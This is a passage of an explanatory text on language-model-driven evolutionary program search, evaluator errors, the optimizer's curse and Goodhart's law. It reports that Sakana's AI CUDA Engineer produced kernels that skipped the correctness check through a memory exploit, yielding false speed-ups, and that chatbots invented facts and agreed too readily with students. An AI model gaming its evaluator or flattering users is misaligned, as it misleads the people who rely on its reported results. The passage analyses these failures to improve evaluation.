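Engineers can usually read a computer program produced by a search more easily than a grid of metal pixels. Koza's genetic programming already produced programs, but it varied them by swapping random branches, and random changes usually break working code. Several recent systems keep the population, scoring and selection of an evolutionary search but use a large language model to make the mutations. The model reads an existing program and proposes an edit, then an evaluator runs and scores the result.

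Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it as the successor to FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that evolved one short function at a time.

### One turn of AlphaEvolve's loop

Before a run, the user writes an initial program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a function that returns one or more scores. The initial program has to run, but it can be crude. The user can also add background material, such as equations or research papers. Each turn of the loop then has five steps:

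1. The controller, an ordinary program that runs the search, picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A language model writes the change as pairs of text blocks, each giving the exact code to find and the code to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the new program, first on small tests that eliminate broken programs and then on harder ones.
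5. The controller stores the new program and its scores in the database.

In one example from the paper, the current program trains an image classifier that is 86.2% accurate. The language model writes that the network is small, increases the number of main blocks from three to six, and switches to a training method that discourages overfitting. The edits are consistent with one another and the code still runs, which random mutation would almost never achieve.

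Novikov and colleagues used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Selection happens when the controller picks parent programs. The database borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, so an unusual program can stay in the database despite a mediocre score. The other divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. A run needs thousands of suggestions, and evaluating a single program can take about 100 hours of computing.

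### Gains inside Google

The table shows AlphaEvolve's main engineering results and its best-known mathematical one. A kernel is a short program that performs one heavy calculation on a specialized chip.

| Task | What AlphaEvolve had to beat | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning jobs in data centres | The rule Google was using | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | Kernel runs 23% faster on average |
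| Attention kernel for a language model | Code that a compiler had already optimized | Runs 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | A description that engineers had already optimized | Removes unnecessary bits |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |

The data-centre problem arises because a machine can run out of memory while its processors are still free, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then useless. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

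score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 8 of each free gives c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 5 processors and 20 gigabytes free gives c = 0.8 and m = 0.2, for a score of −5.25. The formula ranks the first machine higher. That machine would have 4 processors and 4 gigabytes left, while the second would have 16 gigabytes left and only one processor to use them.

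The evaluator was a simulator that used historical records of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent workloads the search had not used, then deployed it across all of Google's machines, where measurements confirmed the simulated gain. By May 2025 the formula had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The reality gap was small partly because the simulator modelled other computers, whose workloads Google records in detail. The formula could do little damage because it only ranked machines the scheduler had already found suitable. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

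The search for a faster Gemini kernel measured running time on real TPUs. It could change how the kernel divided a large multiplication into smaller ones, but not the mathematics, so a bad candidate would be slow but still correct. Half of the matrix sizes collected from users guided the search, and the other half tested the result. The new kernel ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel probably accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

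The scheduling and kernel rules both beat the best ones Google's engineers had, on the same task and measure. So they can reasonably be called superhuman, although outsiders can't check the comparison, as with AlphaChip. The TPU circuit is a weaker result. Google's designers confirmed that the edit to the circuit's description was correct, but the software that later turns the description into a circuit made the same saving independently, so the chip would have had it without the edit.

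### Forty-eight multiplications

The matrix result is easier for outsiders to check. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices ordinarily takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. Other known methods also take fewer than 49, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

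AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication algorithm by evolving a program that searched for it. It started with a standard numerical method and improved it through 15 successive edits. The evaluator scored each program on the smallest number of multiplications it found and how often it found that number from different random starting points. To rule out rounding errors, the evaluator rounded every number in a proposed algorithm to the nearest whole or half before checking that the algorithm multiplied matrices exactly.

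The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the method is applied recursively to larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications. The count is a proxy for speed, as it was in AutoNumerics-Zero. Additions and moving data also take time, so 10% fewer multiplications doesn't make the method 10% faster.

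Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often narrowly. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

### ShinkaEvolve and the cost of a search

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and thousands of evaluations can be expensive. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source alternative from the Japanese company Sakana AI that aims to use far fewer evaluations. The main test was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing within 150 evaluations.

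Part of the saving comes from how the system chooses parents. Each program has a weight:

w = σ(λ(F − F_median)) / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, N is the number of offspring it already has, and λ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. σ converts the difference from the median score into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the median. A median program with no offspring therefore has a weight of 0.5. One of the best programs might have σ close to 1, but after three offspring its weight is only about 0.25, so the search is about twice as likely to choose the median program.

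ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with earlier ones before running it. If the code is more than 95% similar to an existing program, it uses a language model to check whether the difference is meaningful, and discards near-copies. It also sends more requests to the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements.

However, some of the efficiency came from what people had put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem stated the best known result and advised the model to vary the circle sizes, use the corners and try particular optimization software. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve three times with that prompt, and it reached its published result every time. With a prompt containing little expert advice, it reached that result in one of three runs.

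Saving evaluations matters most when each one is slow. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve a formula that balances work among the parts of a language model. Testing each candidate required training a small model, so they tried only 30. The best formula kept a consistent advantage in a model about five times as large, so the small model was a useful proxy.

Newer systems change the search method or apply it to new fields. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) includes EvoX, which changes its own search strategy during a run, and cites 2026 projects that use the approach on compilers (Magellan) and computer architecture (ArchAgent). The *CodeEvolve* paper (2025) describes another open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. AlphaEvolve became generally available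 to Google Cloud customers in 2026, according to an announcement by Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius.

These systems have also been recognized at the Humies Awards. LLaMEA, which uses a language model to evolve optimization algorithms and has also been applied to photonic structures, won silver in 2025. ShinkaEvolve was a finalist in 2026. The gold that year went to AutoNumerics-Zero, which does not use a language model.

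### Dividing the credit between model and search

The AlphaEvolve paper includes ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when the researchers used only a small language model, left out background information, restricted edits to one function, or stopped the system from improving its own prompts. Results also got worse without evolution, when the model received the same initial program every time. Removing evolution or background information worsened results on the sphere problem too. The model and the search therefore both contributed, at least on these two problems.

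Gideoni and colleagues asked whether a much simpler search would do as well. Their first baseline, repeated sampling, sends the same request to a language model many times and keeps the best program. Their second, sampling in rounds, shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for more. Neither favours high-scoring programs along the way. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with models from the same Gemini family and a budget of $20 per problem. Four of the nine show the range of results:

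| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

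Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and repeated sampling did so on four. Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In these tests, a strong language model proposed such good candidates that selecting among them along the way often added little, whereas in Mitchell's eight-bit example selection produced all of the first generation's gain.

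The comparison calls for caution because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem and sometimes used cheaper Gemini models, while the baselines always used the strongest. However, one of the three authors, Sebastian Risi, works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the paper is not a competitor's attack on a rival product.

The simple methods also fall short on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve's 593 is far ahead of 438, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. A good arrangement of spheres comes from many small improvements to an earlier one, and evolution preserves those improvements. The circle results fit this explanation, since repeated sampling did worst there. Lange and colleagues had also found it the weakest option in their own tests of ShinkaEvolve.

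*AutoAssumption* (2026) is a more recent comparison of search methods. Its system, which changes one design assumption at a time instead of editing code freely, was tested against OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, which searches a tree of programs. All three used the same model, evaluator and budget to improve an existing compression method for language models. Their average final scores were 79.3, 79.7 and 78.5, so the choice of search hardly affected the final result. It had more effect on the pace of improvement, since OpenEvolve and AIDE made most of their progress in the first two steps while AutoAssumption improved steadily.

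Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search systems, and compared every program with its parent. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same family of programs. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that added an outside software library or changed the algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score.

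They then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimizer limited to 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. In one run, the search had finished at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. The language model's structural ideas were valuable in these runs, but much of the later search was an inefficient way to adjust numbers.

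How people formulate a problem can matter more than the model or the search method. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. That improvement was about 20 times as large as the original search's, which had moved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Finding a good formulation can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

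None of these studies replaced the language model with random mutation while keeping everything else the same, which would measure the model's contribution most directly. The closest evidence comes from comparing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch used small models, gained nothing from larger ones, and needed millions of samples to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples to evolve hundreds of lines. But its prompts and evaluators are also better, so the stronger models don't account for all of the improvement.

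### Breadth came before the search

AlphaEvolve can work on data centres, circuits and geometry because its language models learned from a vast amount of human text and code. With a genetic algorithm, someone has to define the allowed mutations for each new kind of design, but a language model can suggest sensible changes in any programming language it has learned, including Verilog, which engineers use to describe circuits. Search can therefore handle a wider range of problems.

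There is little evidence here that success at narrow optimization makes the language model more generally capable. AlphaEvolve's search adds programs to a database and leaves the language model unchanged, so finding a better scheduling formula doesn't make Gemini better at geometry. The faster kernel made later Gemini models cheaper to train, but that benefit is indirect. Novikov and colleagues mention related work that also fine-tunes the language model during the search, so that it can retain some of what it learns.

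### Kernels that passed without doing the work

A language model that can write almost any program can also write one that defeats the evaluator. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a Sakana AI system for writing kernels in CUDA, the language used to program Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard AI software library, into CUDA kernels, and an evolutionary search then made the kernels faster. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernels whose output matched.

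The system worked on 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. On 186 of them, its kernels were reportedly at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. Some ran at least 50 times faster. Speed-ups that large should have been a warning, since specialists wrote PyTorch's own kernels.

Within four days, a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check, as Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reported. This was possible because Sakana had published the code. The company confirmed that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and other loopholes in the benchmark. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes the company's statement, in which Sakana apologized, said it had strengthened the evaluator and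 promised a revised paper.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type. The evaluator first runs PyTorch's version, which leaves the right answer in the computer's memory. It then runs the new kernel. If the kernel does nothing and the computer assigns it the same memory, the evaluator reads the old answer and accepts it. No kernel can be faster than one that does nothing, so a score based on speed ranks it above every kernel that computes the answer.

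Later that year, Sakana's researchers ran a new version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded every task with a known loophole, the average fell to 1.49 times. Kernels that exploited loopholes had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some did not need the memory trick, because certain tasks produced nearly the same output whatever the input, or tested only one size of input.

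Their replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. The best kernels on its tasks ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, a much less spectacular but more useful result. The researchers also tuned prompts that have language models screen out incorrect kernels before testing. This saves computing, but the screeners were right only 73% to 82% of the time, so kernels still have to be tested on the hardware.

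Sakana's original results still need checking before use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers went through the kernels marked as correct, starting with the fastest, until they found one that neither cheated nor merely called PyTorch, or ran out of kernels.

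There was a similar risk with AlphaEvolve's attention kernel, because the search could edit the calculation itself and the automatic check used random inputs. Google had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input. Expert review was practical for one important kernel but would be slow for thousands.

A search can also mislead people without any cheating. Gideoni and colleagues evolved programs that answer mathematics competition questions by calling a language model several times. The evolved programs lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation and test questions. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts lost only about 5% and did better on the test. With so few validation questions, the search had partly selected programs that scored well by luck. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar weakness in programming contests.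 On one problem, a ShinkaEvolve program improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

### Students, chatbots and jet engines

The language model that designed parts of a 240 GHz transmitter could check its work in commercial simulation software, but people also ask general language models directly for help with hardware, without an automatic evaluator. In spring 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's JARVIS Challenge gave undergraduates four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI as their main source of engineering help.

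MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) describes how 31 students in seven teams tried to build jet engines. Many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. They had machine shops, engineering software and almost unlimited use of leading language models. Each engine was supposed to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust and complete five one-minute runs on jet fuel.

One team withdrew in the first week, three became finalists, and two tested a complete engine. One of these two, Fast and Fractured, had used AI heavily to compare designs. Its combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns, lit at the first attempt, which is impressive for students with no gas-turbine experience. But its full engine test ended early when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The other team, 811 Crew, had resisted using AI throughout. It started its engine, switched it to jet fuel and produced net thrust,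 although MIT doesn't say how much.

811 Crew also had more experience of turbines and propulsion than Fast and Fractured, so the result doesn't show that AI was no help. Performance correlated strongly with how many years the students had studied. Every team had access to the same models, so there was no comparison group of students working without them. Professor Andreea Bobu, one of the organizers, says the fastest team was experienced and relied heavily on AI, while the winners' scepticism slowed them down.

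The models were most useful for work based on existing knowledge. They summarized textbooks, taught students to use design software, found references, made spreadsheets and compared design options. One team set up an AI agent as its project manager. When the students moved on to detailed drawings and parts in the second week, the models began to invent facts, agree too readily with the students and misunderstand physical objects. Elizabeth Tupaj of 811 Crew concluded that AI "can't do design", at least with the models available that spring.

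An AlphaEvolve run can reject a bad suggestion within seconds or hours, so thousands of bad suggestions do no harm. The students had to recognize a bad idea themselves or discover it after making the part, which is probably why experience mattered so much.

Good advice could not make the machining faster. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, thinks AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering, but says manufacturing was still the slowest step. AI searches found suppliers who had no interest in the students' tight schedule, and Fast and Fractured was delayed week after week. The suppliers who delivered were mostly people the students already knew.

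## How much the search did, and what simulator errors did to it

The seven cases differ greatly in how many candidates the optimizer tried and in how well the best one worked once somebody built or deployed it.

| Case | Evaluations | Evaluator | Against people | Gap on building or deployment | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ST5 antenna | "Millions" | Wire-antenna simulator | Beat one contractor's design on efficiency | Small | Safety margins in the score, bench tests |
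| Patented circuits | 80 hours on 1,000 computers per run | Circuit simulator | Matched the functions of six recent patents | No published measurements | Trusted building blocks, in later work |
| Tone detector | 250,000 | The chip itself | No human design under the same rules | 7% loss elsewhere on the chip, errors when hot or cold | Scoring on five chips at once |
| Swift racing drone | 120 million time steps | Flight simulator | Won 15 of 25 races | Large before correction | 50 seconds of flight data |
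| AlphaChip | About 100,000 layouts per public test run | Proxy cost | Worse timing than experts in all nine public cases | Proxy barely predicts timing | Rewards learned from experts (proposed) |
| Princeton radio parts | 400,000 per search | Neural surrogate | Widest band in its class in 2023 | Small | Full simulation of the finished designs |
| Programs by language models | Thousands (AlphaEvolve) | Tests, simulators and timers | Beat Google's own rules | Small at Google, but Sakana's largest speed-ups were false | Stricter tests, expert review |

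A long search did not always produce a large gap between a design's score and its real performance. The antenna group simulated millions of designs and got antennas that flew. Sakana's archive held only about 30,000 kernels, but some of them skipped the calculation they were supposed to do.

The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to how hard an optimizer searched. AlphaChip's count comes from the settings Cheng and colleagues used, 400 rounds of training with 256 complete layouts each. Their annealing program made about 3.8 billion moves on the Ariane processor and still finished sooner than AlphaChip, because each move shifts only a few macros and takes little computation to score.

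### Selection in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that leaves effort out, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It depends only on how unlikely such a good result would be by chance:

bits = −log₂ P(a random candidate is at least as good)

In Mitchell's eight-bit example, the best starting string had six ones. Of the 256 possible strings, 37 have six or more, so the starting string represents log₂(256/37), or 2.8 bits. The perfect string, all ones, represents 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possible strings that are at least as good as the one the search found.

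If a program draws n candidates at random and keeps the best, the winner will typically be in the top 1/n. The search therefore provides about log₂ n bits of selection, which is about 10 bits for a thousand draws and 20 for a million.

How much the search contributed depends heavily on what counts as random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) measures every result against a "default distribution". A working program from AlphaEvolve would represent thousands of bits of optimisation measured against random text, but far fewer measured against the programs its language model writes when asked. Where Gideoni and colleagues' repeated sampling did as well as evolution, most of the optimisation came from the model's training, and the search added little. The antenna engineers had similarly narrowed the search to antennas with four identical arms before it began.

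The measure also doesn't reflect how much better the winner is. A design that beats 99.9% of candidates represents about 10 bits whether its lead is tiny or enormous. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that weights outcomes by their value, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push that version's number of bits arbitrarily close to zero.

A large number of bits also doesn't mean that a problem was hard. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify and a solution represents 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song, so many more strings qualify and a solution represents fewer bits. Yet a programmer would find the first task trivial and the second very hard. Yudkowsky replied that the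 first would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed.

That reply depends on the test being pass-or-fail. If the test instead counted how many neighbouring bits matched, even a crude search could fix the string a little at a time.

### What cumulative selection added to Thompson's run

Thompson's tone detector took 250,000 evaluations to evolve. Picking the best of that many random strings would have amounted to about 18 bits of selection. His first generation shows how little a few random draws achieve. The best of its 50 random circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise.

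Evolution builds on earlier winners. If the best of 50 candidates became the only parent each time, each generation could add at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Over 5,000 generations, that would allow up to about 28,000 bits, far more than the 1,800 needed to specify the whole string.

Thompson's selection was much weaker than that. On average, the best candidate had only twice as many offspring as the middle one, which is about 0.28 bits per choice of parent, or 1,400 bits along one line of descent. Some of this selection only removed harmful mutations, and the last thousand generations brought no visible improvement.

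Nobody knows how many bits the finished circuit represents, because that depends on what share of all possible strings would work as well as this one. A rough upper limit is 576 bits, the number needed to specify the 32 cells that mattered. If the other 68 cells made no difference, at least one string in 2⁵⁷⁶ would work. Other arrangements might work too, which would lower the figure. But even if it were only a twentieth of the limit, about 29 bits, 250,000 random draws would have had about one chance in 2,000 of finding a working circuit.

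The 5.6-bit ceiling applies to a single line of descent. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses the same logic for animals. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive, selection keeps one in eight and adds 3 bits per generation. An addendum reports that simulated populations with sexual recombination exceeded the essay's limit on genetic information.

The physicist David MacKay's analysis helps to explain why. He studied strings of bits scored by their number of ones, as in Mitchell's example. Random strings of 1,800 bits average 900 ones, with a standard deviation of about 21. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 17 ones, although choosing half the population is only one bit of selection. The survivors have their extra ones in different places, so recombination restores much of the variation and the next generation can make a similar gain.

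MacKay found that a population with recombination can gain on the order of √G correct bits per generation, or about 42 for a string of this length. With mutation alone, it gains at most about one. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, by Andrews and Salzberg, generalizes MacKay's models to help compare genetic algorithms with hill-climbing, which improves one candidate by small random changes.

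These gains require a graded score. If only the perfect string scored anything, every candidate in a random population would score zero, and selection could not favor one over another. Thompson's threshold score probably failed for a similar reason. His graded score let selection start long before any circuit could perform the task.

Recombination probably helped Thompson less than it helps in MacKay's model. His population had converged on similar strings before the scores began to rise, so there were few differences to recombine. The cells in his circuit also affected one another through feedback loops, whereas each bit in MacKay's model adds to fitness independently. But mutation alone may have been fast enough, since the search had about 4,100 generations to find a circuit that needed at most a few hundred bits.

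### Why the winner usually disappoints

Thompson remarks that an evaluation only needs to be accurate enough that noise doesn't hide small improvements. When the search ends, noise also makes the winning design look better than it is.

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes a person who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten options it will average 1.54, and with 30 about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes.

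Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

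The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. Smith and Winkler originally calculated an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Their simulation contained an error, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54.

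Errors do less harm when all the candidates share them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an evaluator adding the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates perfectly. This may be one reason the antenna search worked even though its simulator crudely assumed an infinite metal sheet for every candidate.

To see what independent errors do in a large search, suppose that each score S is the sum of a true value T and an error E, both normally distributed around zero. A high score is then partly merit and partly luck, in proportion to their variances:

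expected T = S × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If the true value T has a standard deviation of 1 and the simulator error E has a standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate's expected true value is 1/1.25, or 0.8, of its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.6 and has a true value of about 2.9. The best of a million scores about 5.4 and has a true value of about 4.4.

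The disappointment grows from 0.7 to 1.1, but the design also improves by about 1.5. With errors of this kind, a longer search is worth running even though its winning score is less reliable.

With a perfect evaluator, searching about 320 candidates would produce a design as good as the one chosen from 1,000 using the simulator, and about 86,000 would match the one chosen from a million. Simulator errors therefore still waste about two-thirds of the smaller search and over 90% of the larger one. Because of these errors, engineers who rely on a safety margin should also widen it as they search more.

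Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the value expected beforehand, as the formula does. Ben-Haim objects that this requires probability distributions that people may not have. One way engineers can estimate these distributions is to test a range of candidates in the real world instead of only the winner.

### What AlphaChip's proxy was worth

Cheng and colleagues' test of 30 routed AlphaChip layouts came close to this. It found rank correlations of 0.40 for wirelength and 0.09 for total delay, which would correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.59 and 0.14 if the quantities were normally distributed. The correlation between score and true value in the example above is 0.89.

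When apparent and real gains are both measured in standard deviations, the ordinary correlation gives the share of the apparent gain that is real. Of 1,000 layouts, the one with the best proxy score would be 3.2 standard deviations better than average on the proxy, about 1.9 better on wirelength, and only about 0.5 better on timing. The timing correlation was estimated from 30 layouts, so its true value could easily be zero.

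The group ran its annealing program with ten random seeds on one 7-nanometre design and routed all ten results. The layout with the lowest proxy cost had a total negative slack of 95.7 nanoseconds, slightly worse than the average of 93.7, and its wirelength was almost exactly average. The layout with the best timing, at 37.3 nanoseconds, ranked sixth on the proxy. Choosing the layout with the lowest proxy cost therefore improved neither timing nor wirelength over the average, though it might have with another ten seeds.

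### When more search makes the design worse

The normal-error example assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors are unrelated to merit. Buggy simulators violate both assumptions.

Suppose the evaluator from the example also has a fault that adds 10 points to one candidate in 10,000, regardless of merit. The table shows the average results as the search grows.

| Candidates | Winning score | True value of winner | True value without the fault |
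| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Suppose a simulator error gives about one candidate design in 10,000 a falsely high score. A small search will probably miss these designs. A search of 10,000 will probably include at least one, and the winner is then often an ordinary design with a very high score. In a search of a million, about 100 candidates benefit from the error, and the search picks the best of those. That design is no better than the best of 100 candidates scored by an accurate simulator.

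A search can exploit errors in a score even when the score correlates well with true quality on ordinary candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each, and the score ranks them correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has the highest score for a spurious reason. Someone who checked a handful of outputs would probably miss it, but a search that drew 100 would have an 87% chance of finding it.

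This is one form of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The outcome depends on the kind of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a search that accepts only candidates that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. It assumes that error and true value are independent.

The expected true value of the accepted candidates also rises without limit if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the expected true value falls back to that of an average candidate, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. In the table, the winner's value eventually recovers because every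 fault adds the same 10 points, but when errors are heavy-tailed, a longer search can keep finding larger ones.

The encouraging half of this result also assumes that true value has no upper bound, but engineering quantities often have one. A mirror can't reflect more than 100% of the light, so once a search has found mirrors close to that limit, any further large gain in score must be error.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of outcomes between these extremes. Optimization remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top candidates falls to zero and eventually turns negative, so that further search does harm. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they suggest what can happen in a real simulator but can't be used to predict when it will.

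### What people have measured

Much of the experimental work on this question concerns reward models, neural networks trained on human preferences to score the output of language models. Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges and optimized a language model to score well on an imperfect copy of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and then declined.

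Normally distributed errors would produce roughly the first part of that curve. In the earlier example, going from a thousand candidates to a million doubled the selection from 10 bits to 20 and raised the true value by half, close to the 41% expected if the value grows with the square root of the bits. The decline needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as the outputs become less like the ones people had judged.

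A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses were approximately normally distributed. Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for text with unusually high rewards. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that this advantage was too small to cause the failure they had proved possible. They warn that future reward models may be worse, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

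A 2026 result shows a proxy failing without any extreme outlier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Wahi in which a search changed the prompts given to a language model that looks for defects. One change led the model to imitate the wording of the expected explanations. This raised its score for matching them from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

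### Which errors the seven cases had

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes the gap between score and quality to the evaluator and treats harder search as what exposes it. The engineering cases support this view, since much the same kind of genetic algorithm produced a working antenna with one simulator and vibrating robots with another.

For the antennas, the radio components and Google's scheduling formula, the evaluators' errors were small compared with the real differences between candidates. The evaluators relied on well-tested equations or detailed records, and later measurements broadly agreed with their results. The evolved programs that lost accuracy on new mathematics questions are a nearly pure example of the optimizer's curse.

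AlphaChip's proxy is a weaker guide, and comparing layouts from different sources makes it look worse. In every fully routed case, the human experts' layouts had better total timing than pre-trained AlphaChip's despite a higher proxy cost, so the proxy evidently leaves out something the experts took into account. But this doesn't show that AlphaChip's layouts got worse as training went on, because the group didn't route layouts from successive stages of a run.

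The falling towers, the vibrating robots and Sakana's false kernels all scored well because their evaluators were faulty. Sakana's false speed-ups were so much larger than the real ones that a single false kernel would outrank every valid one. Layzell's radio receivers are another example, although their evaluator was a physical measurement.

Some errors in Swift's simulator were repeatable and others changed from flight to flight, but more training in the uncorrected simulator would not have removed either kind.

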